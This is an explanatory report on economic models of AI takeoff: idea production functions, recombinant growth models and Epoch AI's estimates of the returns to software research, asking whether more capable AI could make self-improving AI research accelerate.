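# Whether AI capability gains can raise the returns to research in models of AI takeoff

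## The returns parameter and three ways capability could change it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a takeoff model estimates how long that would take. Most of these models centre on a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and those systems do more and better research. The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965 and thought it would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion". The economists and AI researchers who have since modelled the loop mathematically are less sure, because research in most fields gets harder as the field matures, which can offset the gains from having more researchers.

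Part of the loop already exists. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems wrote over 80% of the approved code at the AI company Anthropic in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. They concentrate on software because a company can put a better algorithm to work almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years. If better software could keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in computing hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

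The return to research is the progress that each extra unit of research effort produces. Takeoff models mostly treat this return as constant or falling, but more capable AI might raise it, mainly by making ideas accessible that earlier researchers could not reach.

### The idea production function

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

In economics, an idea production function gives the speed of technological progress, dA/dt, from research effort and the current level of technology, A.

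A is the level of AI software, which researchers usually measure by how little computing power a given result needs. For example, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). On that measure, A rose 700-fold, or about nine and a half doublings.

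R is research effort, which in an AI lab combines human researchers, AI systems working as researchers, and computing power for experiments. δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, as when two teams work on the same idea or one has to wait for the other's results. If a lab doubles its research effort overnight, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^λ. Speed doubles if λ = 1, where no effort is wasted, and rises by about half if λ = 0.6.

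β is idea difficulty, and it is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which is how *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) sets the equation out:

(1/A) dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(−β)

The left side is now the growth rate of A, its proportional increase per year. If A doubles while effort stays the same, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(−β), so at β = 0.5 it falls to about 71% of its previous value. β describes the difficulty of the next doubling of A, not of the next fixed-size increase. When β is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge makes absolute improvements come faster, but not fast enough to maintain the percentage growth rate.

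### How growth theory arrived at β

The economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth model has β = 0 and λ = 1. In this model, doubling the stock of ideas makes each researcher twice as productive at finding new ones. Romer's reasoning is that any number of people can use an idea at once, so an engineer today can use everything earlier engineers worked out. A research workforce of constant size then produces steady exponential growth forever.

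But when the workforce grows, Romer's equation makes growth rates explode, as Jones (2019) explains in *Paul Romer*. US income per person has instead grown at around 2% a year for some 150 years, while research effort has multiplied. Jones (1995) had already argued in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the historical record of industrialised countries contradicts this prediction, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model. His version weakens the link from old ideas to new ones, which means β is above zero in the notation here. Steady growth then requires steadily growing research effort, and in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as R.

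*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates β from data. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. Research productivity is constant in Romer's model, but the paper finds it falling in nearly every case it examines, typically by about 5% a year. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The implied β is about 1/4 for chips, 1 for firms and 3 for the US economy as a whole.

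In *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) recomputed all of those results using other ways of adjusting research spending for wages. One measure of corn research gave a β above 6, while one measure of cotton research gave a β of around −1.7, meaning that research productivity rose. A single unusual crop series is weak evidence for rising returns elsewhere, but the equation allows for them.

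A feedback loop can sustain itself even when ideas are getting harder to find, as the chip figures show. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings of effort. Over the same four decades or so, chip density doubled about 21 times, at one doubling every two years. Each doubling of effort therefore went along with roughly five doublings of density. Research productivity fell sharply, but the return to research was still very high because the technology was improving so quickly. Takeoff depends on how the difficulty of finding ideas compares with the extra research effort that progress makes possible.

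Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the Bloom reading in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They tracked patenting across all US firms and found that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. The increase in patents associated with a 1% rise in research spending within a given firm also grew, from 0.26% to 0.48%. They argue that ideas have kept coming and that something else, perhaps weaker spillovers between firms, has held growth down. They concede that patents are only a subset of ideas.

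This objection matters less for AI takeoff than it might seem to. A measures efficiency, not the number of ideas, so if a lab needs ever more effort per doubling of efficiency, it makes little difference whether good ideas have become scarcer or each one has become less useful. An OECD essay on the dispute also finds considerable consensus that constant proportional gains have tended to need growing research effort. But Fort and colleagues' second point does apply to AI takeoff. Anyone can match the data by choosing a different β for each industry and period, which conflicts with the equation's assumption that β is constant.

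### When AI supplies the effort

Suppose AI systems now do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard move. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort is compute multiplied by efficiency. Write C for the fixed amount of compute, put R = CA into the equation, and it becomes:

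dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies this rate by 2^λ, because there are twice as many researchers, and by 2^(−β), because the remaining problems are harder. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β exceeds 1.

Here are some illustrative values:

| λ | β | r = λ/β | Exponent on A, 1 + λ − β | Growth rate after each doubling of A |
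|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 7% lower |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.0 | unchanged |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7% higher |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 15% higher |

When r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A mathematically reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes A would literally become infinite. Some limit would intervene, and the claim is only that the curve might fit well for a long time before it does.

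The stretch may need to be very long. With β = 0.5, A has to rise ten-billion-fold before progress runs ten times as fast as at the start, compared with a hundred-thousand-fold with β = 0.4. So a modest difference in β greatly changes how much room for improvement an explosion requires. And r alone doesn't determine the pace: λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25 also give r = 1.2, but progress speeds up by only about 3.5% each time A doubles.

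All of this assumes that one doubling of efficiency produces exactly one doubling of research effort. Ord points out that a model built this way describes an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, since the lab gets more copies of the same researcher but no smarter ones. More efficient algorithms also let a lab train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model may be worth more than two copies of the old one. But a doubling of efficiency could also produce less than a doubling of research effort if experiments need a lot of compute and compute isn't growing, because twice as many AI researchers may end up waiting for the same machines.

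Capability conversion is the number of doublings of effective research effort that one doubling of efficiency buys, once all that is in the account. The full definition is then:

r = (λ/β) × capability conversion

The first factor, λ/β, is the research return, meaning the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort when effort grows at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues similarly split the condition into the return to research, a term for how much efficiency raises capability, and a term for how much capability raises research effort.

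The original papers define r differently. Some authors use it for λ/β alone. Estimates from years in which humans did the research can only measure λ/β, so comparing them with 1 implicitly assumes that capability conversion is 1. Chan and colleagues call r the "returns to research effort" and cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI. Ord's r is the exponent 1 + λ − β. When conversion is 1, Ord's r crosses 1 at the same point as λ/β, but its values are otherwise different. For example, the case with β = 0.4 has r = 1.5 in this report and 1.2 in Ord's paper. Jones's older work uses φ in place of 1 − β.

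### A jump, a higher constant, or a rising r

The claim that smarter AI will improve the returns to AI research could mean any of three things, which have quite different consequences.

The weakest of the three is a single jump in speed. For example, a new model might raise a lab's effective research effort tenfold, or better tools might raise δ. With λ = 0.6, ten times the effort makes progress about four times as fast. That could matter a great deal, but the exponents haven't changed, so later progress still depends on r as before. If β is 1.2, so that r is 0.5, the fourfold speedup is gone after a little over three doublings of A. If β is 0.7, it lasts about twenty doublings, by which time software is a million times as efficient and the difference between a jump and an explosion may matter little in practice. Reports that AI has made a company's engineers two or three times as productive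 are evidence of this kind of change, but on their own they don't establish the value of r.

A stronger claim is that capable AI raises r to a new, higher constant. If β drops from 0.5 to 0.4 once AI takes over the research, r rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and each later doubling raises the growth rate by 15% instead of 7%. Raising capability conversion from 1 to 1.25 while β stays at 0.5 would also bring r to 1.5. Each doubling would then raise the growth rate by 19%, because conversion strengthens the workforce effect and leaves difficulty unchanged.

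Another claim is that r itself keeps rising as capability grows. Unlike the other two, this would depart from most existing models. For example, if λ is 0.6, conversion is 1, and β starts at 0.75 and falls by 0.05 with each doubling of A, then r starts at 0.8. Progress slows over the first three doublings, holds steady over the fourth, and accelerates from then on. Someone who measured r early in this sequence would correctly find it below 1 but wrongly predict that progress would fade. The opposite mistake is just as possible, since an r above 1 today could fall as good ideas run out.

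The theory allows r to change. Jones, in his review of Romer's work, remarks that there is no obvious reason for β to stay constant, and that ideas could even become ever easier to find until they suddenly run out. Cunningham and colleagues don't assume constant exponents in their model. They see signs that the gain in research productivity from each step in AI capability has recently been increasing, though it is still too small for self-sustaining acceleration. This evidence concerns capability conversion and doesn't show that β is falling.

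A takeoff can be faster than exponential even if r falls throughout. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A log(A), where the effective exponent on A is always above 1 but falls towards it. Growth in this case keeps accelerating forever, but A never reaches infinity at a finite date.

When r rises, it matters which part of the formula has changed. Smarter researchers act through capability conversion, getting more out of each hour and each experiment while ideas stay as hard to find as before. An expanding adjacent possible, meaning a growing set of ideas one step away from what is already known, would lower β, because each advance would open up new places to look, offsetting some of the fishing-out.

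The two are hard to tell apart in data. If an economist measures R by counting researchers, and the researchers become more capable but not more numerous, the extra progress lowers the estimated β even though no new area of research has opened. A falling β in a lab's records would therefore be weak evidence about the supply of ideas unless the lab had also measured how much its researchers had improved.

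## Recombinant growth models: when more ideas make new ideas easier

The main theoretical reason to expect β to fall is that people often make new ideas by combining old ones. The light bulb, for example, led to desk lamps, spotlights and headlights. Each discovery leaves one fewer idea to find, which makes research harder, but it also gives later researchers another idea to combine with others. Economists call growth that comes from combining existing ideas recombinant growth.

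Recombinant growth models track the number of known ideas, N. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly as N rises. It is much less clear whether this raises the level of technology, A, because most combinations are useless and someone has to find the good ones.

### More pairs than anyone can test

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared research to an agricultural station that breeds new plants by crossing old ones. Researchers combine two known ideas and see whether the result is useful. N ideas make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so quadrupling the ideas from 10 to 40 multiplies the pairs by about 17, from 45 to 780.

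If researchers could test every pair of ideas, progress would explode. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through a case in which 1% of pairs succeed. The first 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then make another 6,076 untested pairs, which yield 61 more. Growth looks roughly exponential for about five rounds, and then each round produces far more ideas than existed before it.

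Weitzman argues that real economies don't do this because testing takes resources. Suppose each test costs $1 million. The whole US economy of 2020 could then pay for 21 million tests a year, according to the essay. That is more than enough for the 1.6 million untested pairs in round five, but far too few for the 153 million in round six. After that, extra pairs don't change the pace.

Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, restates the equation behind this result:

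ΔN = H π(J/H)

H is the number of new pairs, J is the total resources available for testing them, and π is the probability that a pair works, which rises with the resources spent on it. The number of discoveries is ΔN = H × π(J/H). When H is very large, J/H is close to zero, and π(J/H) is approximately π′(0) × J/H, where π′(0) is the slope of π at zero. H then cancels out, leaving ΔN ≈ π′(0) J. A lab with ten billion untested pairs therefore makes about as many discoveries as a lab with one billion if both have the same budget.

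Returns rise in Weitzman's model, but only for a while. As N grows, researchers can spread their effort over more pairs instead of concentrating it on a few, and the effort needed per new idea falls toward a floor of 1/π′(0). Near that floor, each unit of effort produces a constant number of ideas. If A rises in proportion to N, this means β = 1 and λ = 1. With AI doing the research and a capability conversion of 1, r would be exactly 1 and progress would be exponential.

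This conclusion depends on the cost of testing staying constant. The essay reports that, in Weitzman's analysis, growth can become infinite if ideas become easier to combine over time and can stop altogether if they become harder to combine. AI could plausibly make combining easier, since it would supply much of the labour that goes into J, although compute for experiments may still limit the number of tests.

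### The adjacent-possible equation

In *The TAP equation* (2022), the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and co-authors study an equation for how the set of existing things grows by moving into the adjacent possible:

N(t+1) = (1 − μ) N(t) + Σ α_i × (N(t) choose i)

The sum runs over combinations of every size i, from single items up to all N. "N choose i" is the number of combinations of that size, and α_i is the chance that any given one produces something new. This chance is lower for larger combinations. μ is the share of existing things that disappear each period.

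The explosion is easiest to see when μ = 0 and α_i = α^i, so that a pair succeeds with probability α² and a triple with probability α³. The sum then simplifies to (1 + α)^N − 1, so the number of new ideas per period grows exponentially with the number of old ones.

In continuous time, with α = 0.01 and 10 ideas at the start, N takes about 190 periods to reach 100, another 46 to reach 500, and less than one more to reach infinity. Growth looks unremarkable for most of that time, staying between 1% and 2% a period until N passes 100. In the version with separate time steps, N never reaches infinity but soon becomes absurdly large. *The TAP equation* finds the same general pattern of a long plateau followed by a sudden divergence, and also a variant in which exponential growth replaces the plateau.

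If A were proportional to N, this would be an extreme case of rising returns. In the example, the exponent 1 − β is about 1.05 when N is 10, about 1.6 when N is 100, and 5 when N is 500. β is negative from the start and keeps falling.

Kauffman has also applied the idea to economic history with the economist Roger Koppl and others. According to the essay, they argue that random tinkering was bound to produce an industrial revolution somewhere at some time, largely regardless of institutions.

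But the equation has no term for research effort. At N = 500 there are around 10^150 possible combinations, and the equation gives each one a chance to succeed in every period, however many chances it has already had. Weitzman's limit on testing would constrain growth long before there were that many combinations. The equation also treats all ideas as equally valuable and sets no upper limit on the number of ideas.

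New ideas may not be equally useful as ingredients. Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, asked what happens when people start treating a combination as a single component, as engineers do with GPS. Products that use the combination then need fewer components, but there is one more component to search through. They call a combination "expanding" if, on balance, this change increases the number of finished products that can be made from a random handful of components.

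Most combinations fail this test. Of the 128,413 letter combinations that occur in English words, 4,426 were expanding, as were 9,839 of about 65 million combinations of ingredients in recipes. The share was much higher for drugs used together in treatments, at 1,381 of 3,130. Choosing well made a large difference. When Fink and Teimouri added the best available pair 20 times in a row, the number of things they could make rose by a factor of 2 to 28, depending on the domain. Words and recipes differ greatly from machine learning, but these results undermine the assumption that any new idea enlarges the adjacent possible.

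### How much better is the best recipe?

A count of ideas also leaves out their quality. The light bulb mattered because it gave better light than a candle, and an AI lab similarly cares about its best algorithm. Jones (2022, *Recipes and Economic Growth*) therefore asks how quickly the best recipe improves as the number of recipes grows very rapidly.

Each of N ingredients can be in a recipe or not, so there are 2^N possible recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,024 possible recipes, and twenty make 1,048,576. Jones recounts that the economist George Akerlof heard this sort of calculation at a seminar and objected that most of the combinations would be like chicken ice cream. In the model, each recipe's quality is a random draw, and people use only the best one.

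After K draws, the next one has about a 1/K chance of setting a new record, whatever distribution the draws come from. The best quality so far is therefore roughly the level that a random recipe would exceed with probability 1/K.

With an exponential tail, the probability of exceeding quality x is e^(−x). Setting this equal to 1/K gives x = ln K, which is about 7 for ten ingredients and 14 for twenty. With a Pareto tail of index 2, the probability is x^(−2), so x is the square root of K, which is 32 for ten ingredients and 1,024 for twenty. A recipe twice as good is always four times as rare under the Pareto distribution, but under the exponential one each additional unit of quality makes a recipe about 2.7 times as rare, so doubling an already high quality is very hard.

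| Distribution of quality | Best of 2^10 recipes | Best of 2^20 recipes | β if each new ingredient takes fixed effort | β if each recipe takes fixed effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | about 2 | rises without limit |
| Exponential | 7 | 14 | 1 | rises without limit |
| Pareto, index 2 | 32 | 1,024 | 0 | 2 |

The last two columns translate the cases into β, with A as the quality of the best recipe and λ = 1. In Jones's model researchers process ingredients, and whoever adds the 21st ingredient learns the quality of another million recipes. With a Pareto tail, each ingredient raises A by 41% however high A already is, so β = 0. With an exponential tail, each ingredient adds a constant amount to A, so β = 1, as in Weitzman's long run, though for a different reason.

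Progress is much harder if researchers have to pay to test every recipe. Doubling A then quadruples the number of tests needed with a Pareto tail and squares it with an exponential tail. The essay objects that progress in Jones's model would slow because the number of recipes to test grows faster than research budgets, even if those budgets grow exponentially. Jones's result requires people to sort through the recipes at almost no cost and do costly research only on the promising ones. The essay compares this to Henri Poincaré's description of mathematical invention, in which useless combinations never come to mind.

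This may be the most promising way to lower β, since an AI system that could judge recipes without testing them would move research from the last column of the table towards the one before it. With a Pareto tail, β could fall from 2 to 0. But no value in the table is negative, and even a combinatorial explosion of recipes doesn't bring β below zero unless adding ingredients also gets easier as their number grows.

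Jones takes the substantial increase in patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications as evidence for thin tails. An earlier model with a Pareto tail predicts a constant flow of valuable new ideas, because each one brings a proportional improvement. With thinner tails, each idea brings a small gain, so steady growth requires an ever larger flow. The evidence is indirect and concerns the economy as a whole, and the tail for AI algorithms could be different.

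### How AI could change the search

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, build a recombinant model with separate parameters for the things AI might improve. With some symbols changed, it is:

dN/dt = δ R^λ × (2^(θ N^a) − 1)/θ

When the world knows N ideas, a researcher has access to N^a of them, with a between 0 and 1. If a = 0.5, a researcher has access to 100 ideas when the world knows 10,000, and 1,000 when it knows a million. The accessible share falls from 1% to 0.1%, which economists call the burden of knowledge. The accessible ideas can be combined in 2^(N^a) ways, and θ determines how well researchers can exploit an increase in the number of combinations. δ again sets the overall pace.

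Raising δ boosts research without changing the long-run growth rate. Raising a does more because, when θ is zero, it lowers β. The equation then reduces to dN/dt = δ ln(2) R^λ N^a, which is the ordinary idea production function with a in place of 1 − β. If an AI research assistant improved access to knowledge enough to raise a from 0.5 to 0.6, β would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Better access can't push β below zero, though, because a researcher who already knows everything has a = 1 and β = 0. These results describe the number of ideas, and they carry over to A only if a typical new idea keeps bringing the same absolute gain in efficiency.

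θ is where returns could really take off. Take a = 0.5 and θ = 0.01. With 10,000 known ideas, a researcher makes about 44% more discoveries than with θ = 0. With a million known ideas, the researcher makes almost 150 times as many. If research effort stays constant, the growth rate of N falls by a quarter as N goes from 10,000 to 40,000, but by the time N reaches a million it is ten times its original level. An economist who studied only the early part would conclude that ideas were getting harder to find.

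Agrawal and colleagues avoid this explosion by assuming that θ falls towards zero as N grows. One reason they give is that ever-rising growth rates would break any reasonable growth model, but that isn't evidence that θ falls. The other is that the space of combinations eventually becomes too complex for any search technology, including AI. Under this assumption, using AI to raise θ would speed up discovery for a time but leave the long-run growth rate unchanged.

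Just 266 ideas can be combined in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe, and the US patent system has over 150,000 subclasses of technology, according to the essay. But researchers don't find good ideas by checking every combination. A chemist ignores almost every possible molecule, and a better predictive model would let the chemist ignore more of them. Agrawal and colleagues describe θ in similar terms. A researcher with θ = 0 changes one component at a time, while one with a higher θ can search a larger fraction of the combinations.

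A falling θ isn't enough to prevent the explosion, either, because the outcome depends on the product θN^a. If that product stays constant, the equation behaves like the ordinary one with a larger δ. If θ falls more slowly than N^a rises, the product keeps growing and discovery still accelerates without limit. An explosion therefore depends on whether AI gets better at searching fast enough to keep up with a search space that its own discoveries are enlarging. Agrawal and colleagues assume that it doesn't, and none of the recombinant models measures whether it does.

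A later model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), is closer to how scientists use AI today. In it, a predictive model ranks candidates, such as drug molecules, by their chance of success. The scientist tests them from the top down and stops at the first success, or when the next candidate's chance is too low to justify the cost of a test. Better predictions lead to more successes, shorter searches and higher profits.

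For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates work. Testing them in random order takes 91 tests on average to find one that does. If AI can tell that all 10 are in a particular group of 100, it takes about 9. Even perfect prediction can't reduce the number below one test per success. In a fixed set of candidates, better prediction therefore acts like a one-off increase in δ, and it lowers β only if prediction keeps improving as the problems get harder. According to the 2023 paper, much of the gain may never arrive unless labs invest in testing capacity.

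### Reaching for distant ideas

Even if AI makes more combinations accessible, researchers may not choose to pursue them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine are. Distant combinations fail more often but bring larger advances when they work. In the model, AI helps at every distance, but most with distant combinations, because it gives firms access to fields their staff don't know.

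At low levels of automation, better AI leads firms to combine ideas that are further apart. But their competitors have AI too, so innovations arrive more often across the economy and each innovator enjoys a monopoly for a shorter time. This reduces the expected reward for a risky attempt to combine distant ideas. Under certain conditions, automating more research tasks beyond some threshold makes firms go back to combining ideas that are close together.

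Growth can still increase at that point because smaller innovations come more often. In the paper's simulations, growth can also rise and then fall if the distance shrinks quickly enough. The result depends on commercial competition, so it may not apply to a company that uses AI mainly to improve its own models. Still, it shows that the adjacent possible can grow while the range of research shrinks.

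Bazzichi and colleagues describe two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which the order is reversed. In these models, weak AI encourages incremental work, and only sufficiently capable AI makes scientists attempt more novel research. The evidence they review is also mixed. One study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. But basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased after the protein-structure model AlphaFold2 appeared.

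### What recombination in AI papers can show

There is good evidence that recombination is common. Jones cites a study of US patents in which the share based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50% in the 1800s to over 75% in recent decades. For AI research, *CHIMERA* (Sternlicht and Hope, 2025) used a language model to search the abstracts of AI papers from 2019 to 2024 for descriptions of combining ideas or borrowing one from elsewhere.

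They found 28,164 cases. About two-thirds were blends, where AI researchers merge several concepts into one method, and fewer than 10% of the blends crossed disciplines. The rest were inspirations, where an idea from one area suggests a solution in another, and more than half of those crossed disciplines. For example, one team modelled how robots explore unfamiliar terrain on how dogs herd sheep.

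The totals are rough. The language model was nearly as good as human annotators at telling whether an abstract described a recombination, but considerably worse at identifying which ideas were combined. On that task it scored 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 for agreement between humans. The dataset also includes only recombinations that authors state explicitly in the abstract, so it misses any they didn't notice or thought too obvious to mention.

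More importantly, CHIMERA can't show whether returns are rising. It records successful combinations that became papers, but not the failed attempts, the effort behind each combination or the resulting gain in efficiency. The number of recombinations could rise just because the number of researchers did. To estimate β from data like these, someone would have to measure whether the same effort produces a larger or smaller percentage improvement as the stock of ideas grows.

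### The test of a constant number of researchers

The strong claim about recombination is that β is negative, meaning that existing ideas help so much that percentage growth accelerates even without additional effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find this fairly implausible, though they don't rule it out. They argue that if β were negative (1 − β > 1), a fixed number of human researchers would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

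With constant effort and β = −0.1, the growth rate of A would rise by 7% with each doubling of A. Over the nine and a half doublings since GPT-2, an AI lab with a fixed staff and stock of chips should have seen its rate of progress nearly double. No leading lab has tested this, since they have all expanded enormously. But Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell in nearly every technology they examined, whereas it would have risen if β were negative.

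The acceleration in long-run economic growth doesn't pass the test either. Income per person barely changed for most of the past two thousand years and then rose sharply, much as the adjacent-possible equation would predict. But the population also grew over that period, so more people could have ideas.

This argument doesn't settle the question for AI. The examples with θ = 0.01 and with the adjacent-possible equation both have long periods in which nothing remarkable happens, so the absence of acceleration so far doesn't prove that it will never come. Human researchers may also be unable to use most of the combinations available to them. AI systems with much better access and judgement might face a different β, and stronger models might be able to use whole bands of ideas that weaker ones can't. But anyone who expects β to turn negative needs a reason to think the threshold lies within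 the range that AI software will cover, and the recombinant models don't provide one.

The weaker claim that β may fall without reaching zero is consistent with the historical record. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β falls from 0.7 to 0.5 because AI improves access to existing knowledge. With a constant number of human researchers, progress slows in both cases, with the growth rate dropping by 38% per doubling of A before the change and by 29% after it. But once AI does the research, with a capability conversion of 1, the same change raises r from 0.86 to 1.2, so progress accelerates instead of gradually slowing.

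## Epoch AI's estimates and the part played by larger computers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has made many of the empirical attempts to determine whether r for AI software is close enough to 1 for such a change in β to matter. *Estimating Idea Production*, by its researchers Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, infers λ and β from the histories of several technologies. Because humans did the research in those histories, the paper estimates the research return, λ/β, rather than r.

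### Inferring a return from a history

The crudest way to estimate the research return is to divide the growth rate of A by that of R, which works if both rates are steady. US productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research input grew by 5.15% a year, which gives a return of about 0.27.

But a technology can improve for years at a pace that its research effort couldn't sustain, and then this ratio is too high. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho therefore prefer to fit the whole idea production function. Solved for the change in A between two dates, it becomes:

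A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β δ ∫ R^λ dt

The integral adds up R^λ over the time between the two dates. Epoch AI adds random noise to this equation and looks for the values of λ, β and δ that make the observed history most likely. Because there are three unknowns, it needs values of A on at least four dates.

A long history may still contain little information if effort and efficiency rise together. In the US productivity data, the correlation between the two is 0.974, so 66 annual observations provide only about as much information as three would for telling λ and β apart. The fit can't rule out λ = 0, which would mean that adding researchers had no effect. Bloom and colleagues' result for the US economy as a whole therefore depends on assuming that they chose the right measure of research effort.

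### Computer chess

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program that its contributors update constantly. They publish how much stronger each version plays, in Elo points (the standard rating for chess players), and how many Elo points the program gains from extra computing time. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used the gains from computing time to convert each version's improvement into a gain in efficiency. A version that plays about 99 points better counts as twice as efficient, because doubling the computing time would have brought the same improvement. This gave them 255 observations of A between 2013 and 2024.

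For R, Epoch AI used the number of tests completed per day on Fishtest, the network of computers on which contributors try out proposed changes to Stockfish. It also chose a noise model that allows occasional large jumps, because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when it began using a small neural network to evaluate positions.

The best fit has λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives a research return of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The range within two standard errors is about 0.5 to 1.1. If AI took over this research with a capability conversion of 1, the central values imply that the growth rate would fall by about 6% each time A doubled, but the range includes returns above 1, so these are still possible.

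Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23%) would have given a very different answer, 2.4. That ratio is misleading because the shortcut requires steady growth, and Stockfish's progress was slowing. The fitted exponents show that growing difficulty was reducing the growth rate by about 26% a year (0.48 × 55%), while extra testing was adding back only about 9% (0.39 × 23%).

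There is reasonable evidence that research effort had some effect. When Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho fitted models to the first 80% of the data, the remaining 20% was about 16 times as likely under the model that included research effort as under one that did not. But contributors may have run more tests when they had promising ideas, which would distort the estimate in an unknown direction, and the researchers found no way to correct for this.

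Chess is also an awkward guide to AI research because the estimate measures effort in tests, which are experiments that use computing power. A lab with more AI researchers but no more chips couldn't easily expand testing in the same way.

### Four domains with one observation each

For other kinds of software, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had only an average rate of improvement over a period of years. They measured effort by counting the authors who published on each subject.

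| Domain | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Research return (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

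One observation can't determine three unknowns, so Epoch AI's researchers used Bayesian inference. They started with a wide range of plausible values, with a median return of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37, and narrowed it using the single growth rate. The result is sensitive to that starting range. The data can also be rough. For example, the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers comes from a paper's remark that software had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for chips.

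All four medians are above 1, but Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same research, puts more weight on the chess estimate because the data are better. It also points out that the computer vision figure is about the compute needed for training, while the reinforcement learning figure is about the number of trials a system needs. Neither directly gives the number of AI researchers a lab could run on its chips. The research group Forethought nevertheless used the computer vision figure of 1.4, after several adjustments, as the starting point for its own takeoff estimates.

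All of these fits assume that λ and β are constant, so none of them could detect a rising return. Even without that assumption, a single average growth rate contains no information about a trend. The chess data could reveal a trend, but only a large one. If the information were spread evenly over the 11 years, an estimate from each half would have a standard error of about 0.21. The return would then have to change by about 0.6 between halves, for example from 0.5 to 1.1, to be distinguishable from noise.

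The model assumes an unchanging distribution, so it treats the jump in 2020 as a lucky draw. If the adjacent possible is expanding, the jump might instead have happened because neural networks opened a new area of research in which improvements were easier to find for a while. The series contains only one such jump, so the data aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Estimates for language models

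In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended this research to language models and made new estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Their central estimates of the research return range from 1.2 to 1.9, the figures Chan and colleagues cite, and are highest for language models. The intervals were wide, and Ho and Whitfill spent most of their article explaining why they didn't trust the numbers.

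Epoch AI had measured research effort by counting papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, relies on residual connections, a technique that drew heavily on computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out the effort that went into developing that technique.

Epoch AI therefore tried a second measure based on OpenAI's own inputs between 2022 and 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Epoch gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of spending, so combined effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency grew about threefold a year, which gives a return of 0.96. This measure leaves out academics and other companies, whose inputs probably grew more slowly, so the true return may be higher.

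Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour but the stock of chips for experiments is fixed. If labour has a weight of only a third in effective research effort, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies that effort by 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. Capability conversion is then 1/3, and even a research return of 1.9 gives an r of only 0.63. It is uncertain whether labour and compute combine in this way. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily one can replace the other in AI labs, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

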